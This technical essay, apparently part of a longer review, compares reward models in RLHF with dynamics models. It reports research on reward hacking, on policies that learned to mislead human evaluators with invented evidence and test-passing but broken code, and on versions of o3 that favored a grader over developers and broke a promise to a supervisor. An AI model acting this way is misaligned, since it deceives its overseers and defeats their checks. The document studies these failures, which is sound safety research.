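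The researchers then found five changes in the outputs that training against an ensemble did not prevent. The share of chatbot answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate, but do not eliminate, reward hacking."

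Label bias doesn't explain all five habits. People preferred slightly longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference. But lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models probably generalized to unfamiliar answers in the same wrong way.

Disagreement between reward models can also be meaningless. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so two models with identical preferences can score the same response 5 points apart. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Dynamics models don't have this problem when they predict measured quantities such as temperature.

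### Missing data and shared error

Suppose three reward models were trained on labels that favor length. They score a padded answer 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, and all score a better, shorter answer 0.70. The standard deviation for the padded answer is about 0.008, so subtracting it leaves a score of 0.892, still far ahead of the shorter answer. $\lambda$ would have to exceed 24 to reverse the choice, and a penalty that strong would also reject good answers over trivial disagreements.

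Other ways of combining the scores don't help. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three of Coste and colleagues' rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the reward models' scores. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. Since the exact formula always gives a value between the minimum and the mean, the padded answer can't score below 0.89.

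Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why by splitting each reward model's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ models share and an independent part $u_j$ of its own. Then

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\text{Var}(c)+\frac{\text{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u_j),$$

where disagreement is the variance among the scores. The shared error is absent from the second formula. If both parts have a variance of 1, using 100 models instead of five lowers the variance of the mean's error only from 1.2 to 1.01.

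Afrin and Shihab also prove that engineers can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. If all the models score an answer 0.90, its true quality might be 0.90, or it might be 0.50 with a shared error of 0.40. Engineers need evidence from outside the ensemble to tell which. Because that evidence may also have errors, Afrin and Shihab recommend two sources that work differently, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

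MOPO's guarantee has the same problem. Its reasoning also applies to reward models and is even simpler for a single answer. If $u$ is at least as large as the reward model's error, the score minus $u$ never exceeds the true reward. But disagreement isn't an upper bound on the error. For the padded answer, disagreement is 0.008, while the true error may be 0.40.

### Reward-model tests from 2026

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily remove shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small language model on math problems, with a reward averaged over four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy first improved, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. The policy had found answers that got high rewards from all the evaluators. This experiment used the mean, so it doesn't directly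 test a penalty on disagreement.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports averaging in theory. It proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the starting policy's answers, improvements in its score carry over to true quality. It also calculates how quickly averaging brings an ensemble closer to the true reward. Under Afrin and Shihab's formula, the error the models share limits how close averaging can bring the ensemble.

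*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward where members of an ensemble disagree, and also where the people who labeled the data disagree. This cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, though in control and simple decision tasks rather than language-model training. Disagreement among annotators can help identify contested judgments, but not a bias that nearly all annotators share.

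*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as requiring too much computation for large language models that train on fresh answers. It instead uses one reward model that gives a range for each score, calibrated so that the ranges contain the target value at a chosen rate. Guarantees of that rate normally assume that new answers resemble those used for calibration, which becomes less true as the policy changes. The ranges will also favor longer answers if the calibration labels do.

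### The same blind spots in dynamics models

Members of a dynamics ensemble share errors too, because they usually have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings. Singh notes that the robot model's five predictors even share most of one network, so they can disagree only about what that network passes on. If the thermostat's records leave out the open window, more data will only make the models agree more closely on the same misleading average, so MOPO's penalty won't rise and MOReL won't halt.

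Missing data can also cause errors in reward models. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first and second options 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, a reward model fitted exactly to the data rates it infinitely higher than the first, and the policy chooses it.

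Pessimism about rarely compared options would prevent this mistake, but an ensemble might not detect it. If every member fits the same 1,001 comparisons exactly, they all make the same error. Engineers can instead train each member on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. About 37% of the samples will omit the misleading comparison, so the members trained on them will have no data favoring the third option. Zhu and colleagues instead gradually replace the recorded choices with the model's own probabilities, so that a single comparison has little influence.

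Missing data and shared error therefore occur in both settings, but not equally often. If several dynamics models are trained on recordings that contain everything that matters and cover a region well, their agreement there usually means they are right. Reward models can agree and still be wrong about a kind of answer that their training data covers thoroughly, because the human labels can be biased. This may be one reason disagreement helped RENEW choose which maze predictions to check, but was no better than random choice in a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, as cited by Afrin and Shihab.

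Engineers can also use real outcomes to find errors that the dynamics models share. Chen and colleagues trained their error estimator by replaying recorded actions in the video model and comparing the generated video with the real recording. An estimator trained this way can learn to detect mistakes that every copy of the video model would make. But its measure of error combines four scores for features such as depth and motion, and good scores on these don't guarantee that the physics is right.

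Penalizing disagreement carries over from dynamics models to reward models if the exploitable errors come from missing data or random label noise, and if the models are varied enough to disagree about them. It doesn't protect against a bias in the labels or a mistake that all the models make on unfamiliar answers. A team can find out which kind of error it has by collecting answers from its current policy, judging them by a method that doesn't share the labels' bias, and checking whether the reward models disagree most about the answers they overrate. If they don't, adding more models of the same kind won't help. A robotics team should make the same check with real trials, since its dynamics models may all make the same mistake.

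## Retraining on what the current policy does

KL limits and uncertainty penalties keep a policy away from places where its model may be wrong. Engineers can also correct the model in those places. The current policy shows them where to look, because a policy that profits from an error keeps going back to it. The loop has the same four steps in both settings:

| Step | Dynamics model | Reward model |
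|---|---|---|
| Run the policy | It acts in the real environment | It writes two or more answers to each new prompt |
| Label what it did | Instruments record the next states | People choose the better answers |
| Retrain the model | On the recorded transitions | On the recorded choices |
| Train the policy again | In the new dynamics model | Against the new reward model |

For dynamics models, the loop goes back to Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1991. Researchers call the RLHF version iterated or online RLHF.

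Retraining on what the current policy does is better at correcting overestimates, which policies exploit, than underestimates. If the dynamics model predicts that a risky action succeeds 60% of the time when it really succeeds 30% of the time, the policy chooses it, and the recorded failures bring the retrained model's estimate down toward 30%. If the two numbers were swapped, the error could persist, because the policy would avoid the action and never produce the data that could correct the model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the same weakness in RLHF, where a policy that gives the best answer a very low probability may never write it, so nobody labels it.

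Retraining also can't make a model more accurate than its labels. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model's score for an answer, $h$ the score that would match people's judgments, and $r^*$ the answer's true quality. Then

$$\hat r-r^*=(\hat r-h)+(h-r^*).$$

Suppose a padded answer has a score of 0.9, people rate it 0.8, and its true quality is 0.5. With enough new labels, the score falls to 0.8, which removes a quarter of the error. The remaining 0.3 is the judges' own error, which may grow if the policy learns to mislead them more. For a dynamics model, $h$ corresponds to an instrument's reading. A thermometer can be wrong too, but training a policy doesn't usually make it less accurate.

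### Repairing a game simulator

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) ran the loop on a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes lined with towers. A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building. The dynamics model tracks 206 units and learns how they move, fight, heal and die, while hand-written rules cover a few events, such as the arrival of new soldiers. One policy controls all five heroes on one team and plays against the game's built-in policy.

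The policy learned only from imagined rollouts of 1,400 steps. Real games, which last up to 6,000 steps, were used to train the dynamics model and to choose which version of the policy to keep. The dynamics model and the policy trained at the same time, and the policy received an updated model about every seven minutes. A quarter of the model's training data came from the current policy's 100 most recent real games.

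The original dynamics model was trained on games played by the built-in policy, scripted bots and random players. On games like these, it predicted about the right number of tower falls. Kieto then tested it on 100 games that the final policy had played and none of the models had trained on. The original model predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls, an error in the policy's favor.

| Dynamics model | Predicted tower falls per real one | Predicted falls that really happened | Error in hero position after 200 steps |
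|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.79 | 29% | 22.8 cells |
| After a first round of retraining | 1.27 | 40% | 13.6 cells |
| After continuous retraining | 1.16 | 52% | 9.7 cells |

The final policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%) from one side of the map, up from 33.7% before the loop, and never won from the other. The game favors the first side, since the built-in policy wins every game against itself from there and none from the other side. But an untrained policy lost or ran out of time in all 300 of its games from the favorable side, so starting there isn't enough to win.

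Several things changed during the loop, so Kieto measured the effect of the repair separately. Starting from a policy that won 53% of its games, Kieto continued training in either the original dynamics model or a retrained one, keeping the model fixed. The final win rate was 49.0% with the original model and 58.2% with the retrained one, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).

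Retraining alone did not stop exploitation. In two earlier runs of the loop, the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. It was learning to avoid fights, which raised reward in the imagined games because the dynamics model gave heroes too much experience for playing safely and the reward penalized dying. During the collapse, imagined reward correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23), while the number of real kills correlated strongly with them (0.84).

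Kieto then removed the death penalty and added a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the best version so far. A new version replaced that one only if it won at least nine more of 300 fresh real games. With both changes, the policy no longer collapsed. When each change was tested alone, in one run each, the KL penalty prevented the collapse, while removing the death penalty only delayed it by about ten updates.

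The retrained model still had large errors. Heroes died in it only 42% as often as in the real game, and the final policy lost 3.3 heroes for each enemy it killed. Kieto suggests that a policy picks up its model's weaknesses, but this policy had played much the same way before the loop began.

The loop also used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. At the pace of the robot in *RoboDojo*, that many trials would take about 36 days. Kieto ran each version of the loop only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

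The labels stayed accurate throughout because Kieto stored each real game as a random seed and a list of actions, then replayed it to recover the exact state at every step. A policy can't make that record less accurate, however good it becomes at winning.

### Four rounds of RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the loop on reward models. In each of four rounds, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these choices and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

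They compared three ways of using the data: pooling all rounds, keeping only the latest round, and drawing a sample of constant size from all rounds. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Gold scores fell below zero beyond about 200 nats after one round of RLHF, but stayed above zero after four rounds with all three methods.

By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model four times as much data as the other two methods. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of pooling's advantage probably came from having more data.

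Improvements shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version. One reason is that new labels are based on the policy's answers before the next round of training changes it. Within each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again as the policy moved away from the answers the reward model had trained on.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy couldn't recover from strong overoptimization, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model may therefore fail to undo behavior that a policy learned from a worse one. As a similar safeguard, Kieto's loop returned to the best earlier version if three evaluations in a row fell to half of that version's wins.

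The loop may never reach its goal, a reward model that stays the same after a policy trains against it and judges label the results. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress toward such a model, but the theorem applies only if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure this. If two kinds of answer have almost the same score, a small correction can switch the policy from one to the other. A small correction to a dynamics model can likewise switch a policy from one route to another.

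### Predicting the effect of a correction

Engineers can partly predict how a policy will respond to a new reward model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, collect answers from the current policy and score them with both the old and the new reward model. For a feature $f$ of an answer, such as its number of headings, they predict

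$$\text{change in average } f\;\approx\;\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\Delta r),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the change in an answer's score, the covariance is between answers to the same prompt, and $\kappa$ is a fitted constant. If answers with more headings gain more from the correction than other answers do, the policy should start writing more headings.

The researchers built eight artificial corrections and tested them in training runs that started from six partly trained policies. Two corrections made answers grow uncontrollably long, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. For the other six, the forecast explained 82% of the change in headings, list items and length after 200 steps.

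They also used the method to predict which corrections would most reduce the gap between proxy and gold scores. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial corrections had reversed, although three real upgrades to the reward model kept their order. A correction that looks best early in training can therefore become one of the worst, so a team needs fresh answers from the policy as training continues.

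New answers from the current policy are less informative for retraining the reward model if they all share the same bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), RLHF raised the share of answers with a bias to nearly 100%. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rank new answers from that policy, added the rankings to the old data and retrained the reward model. Later rounds reduced the bias, but the answers' win rate also improved less.

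The bias fell because both answers in most of the new pairs had it, so choosing between them no longer rewarded it, but couldn't penalize it either. If every answer flatters the user, a judge who dislikes flattery can't show that dislike by picking one. Pairing new answers with answers from an earlier policy would let the judge do so.

Some methods retrain the reward model without new human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step, using its own scores to sort the policy's latest answers into good and bad examples. This helps the reward model keep up with the policy. But if the reward model already overrates padded answers, it will tend to sort them into the good group.

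### A judge that can't be misled

Wolf and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the loop works with human labels. Their gold reward model defines true quality, so $h$ equals $r^*$ and the judge's error is zero by design. If the gold model scored a made-up quotation highly, that would count as an improvement. A human evaluator who accepted the quotation would be making a mistake, and the policy could learn to cause more such mistakes.

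Researchers can reduce their dependence on one gold model by using several. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits narrow the gap between proxy and gold rewards, and its results were in the same direction under two gold models and a separate judge model. But the judge model tended to pick whichever answer came first. Agreement among models also doesn't show how people would react to the same answers.

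### People judging answers before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real evaluators on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

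The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The ten programming evaluators were students with experience in Python. All earned more for correct decisions, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained one reading policy against a reward model fitted to people's ratings of arguments on this task, and another against a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated evaluators in a pilot study who had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

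| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row, the *false-positive rate*, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

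The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests, but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless.

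Wen and colleagues also trained policies with rewards based on the true answer, rewarding a correct choice in the reading task and a program that passed every test in the programming task. On 160 of the original questions, correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. The reading policy's arguments were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure. On programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

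The study trained each policy once and didn't retrain the reward models, but its results indicate how evaluators would label answers in a second round. With the general reward, evaluators accepted 70% of the wrong answers (last row of the table). A reward model retrained on those judgments would learn to score many wrong answers highly.

### How far the result generalizes

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether this was ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning of it during training, which was too little to determine the right answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. Since the reward model couldn't recognize the right answer either, the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

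Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full passage and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but hid the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy.

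They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so evaluators might still have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. For programming, they found that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

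Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They write that common training software cuts texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to do the same. They hid the passage from the task-specific reward model because real evaluators often don't have time to check a long source. Their original paper mentions neither choice and presents the setup as standard practice.

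Given this criticism, the study is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It still shows that evaluators can become less accurate when a policy trains against a reward that can't measure whether an answer is right. Developers may face the same situation on tasks that are too hard for the policy or take too long to check.

### Policies that try to please the grader

Accurate labels can also train a policy to pursue the wrong goal, because they assess only its behavior and not the reasons for it. A policy may score well because it tries to do what its developers want, or because it works out what the grader rewards and does that.

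*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a test that separates the two. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI train two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one coding style and developers who want another. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy tends to use the style that the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is siding with the grader over its developers.

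The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to satisfy one known party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions favored the grader more strongly, on average, across 14 coding evaluations.

In another test, this time of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. After reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

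The grader in these documents was an automated program, so the study doesn't show that the model would try to please or mislead human judges. The measurements cover mainly coding tasks, and the documents may have made the models think more about honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, warns that training against bad behavior may change only what the model believes the grader rewards. The model could then behave well where it expects grading and differently elsewhere. Recorded transitions don't have this weakness, because an object falls the same way whether or not anyone records it.

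### Helping people judge

Language models can help evaluators by breaking a task into parts, writing tests, criticizing an answer or debating each other. Wen and colleagues cite studies of all four, but note that most did not test the method on subtle, misleading errors. Saunders and colleagues did test this in their 2022 study of critiques. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions, but Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

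Wen and colleagues tried a detector meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' policy. So a detector that catches planted deception may not catch errors that arise during ordinary training.

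The larger improvements came from making correctness easier to check. Training on the true answer raised correctness without making evaluators much easier to fool, and access to the full passage raised accuracy in the critics' rerun. Where no automatic check exists, more time may help. The reference answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

A team can check its quick judgments against slow ones of this kind. In each round, a few careful evaluators can take as long as they need to judge a random sample of the policy's answers, and the team can then calculate what share of the wrong answers the ordinary evaluators accepted. If that share is growing, another round of retraining is likely to make the reward model worse.

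The retraining loop used for dynamics models also works for reward models, as long as the labels stay accurate while the policy learns to score well. In both settings, teams should keep their older data, be ready to return to an earlier policy, and limit how far the policy moves between rounds. Kieto's success doesn't show that repeated rounds will correct a reward model if the policy can make the judges of its outputs less accurate. A robotics team faces the same risk if people decide whether a grasp succeeded by watching videos.
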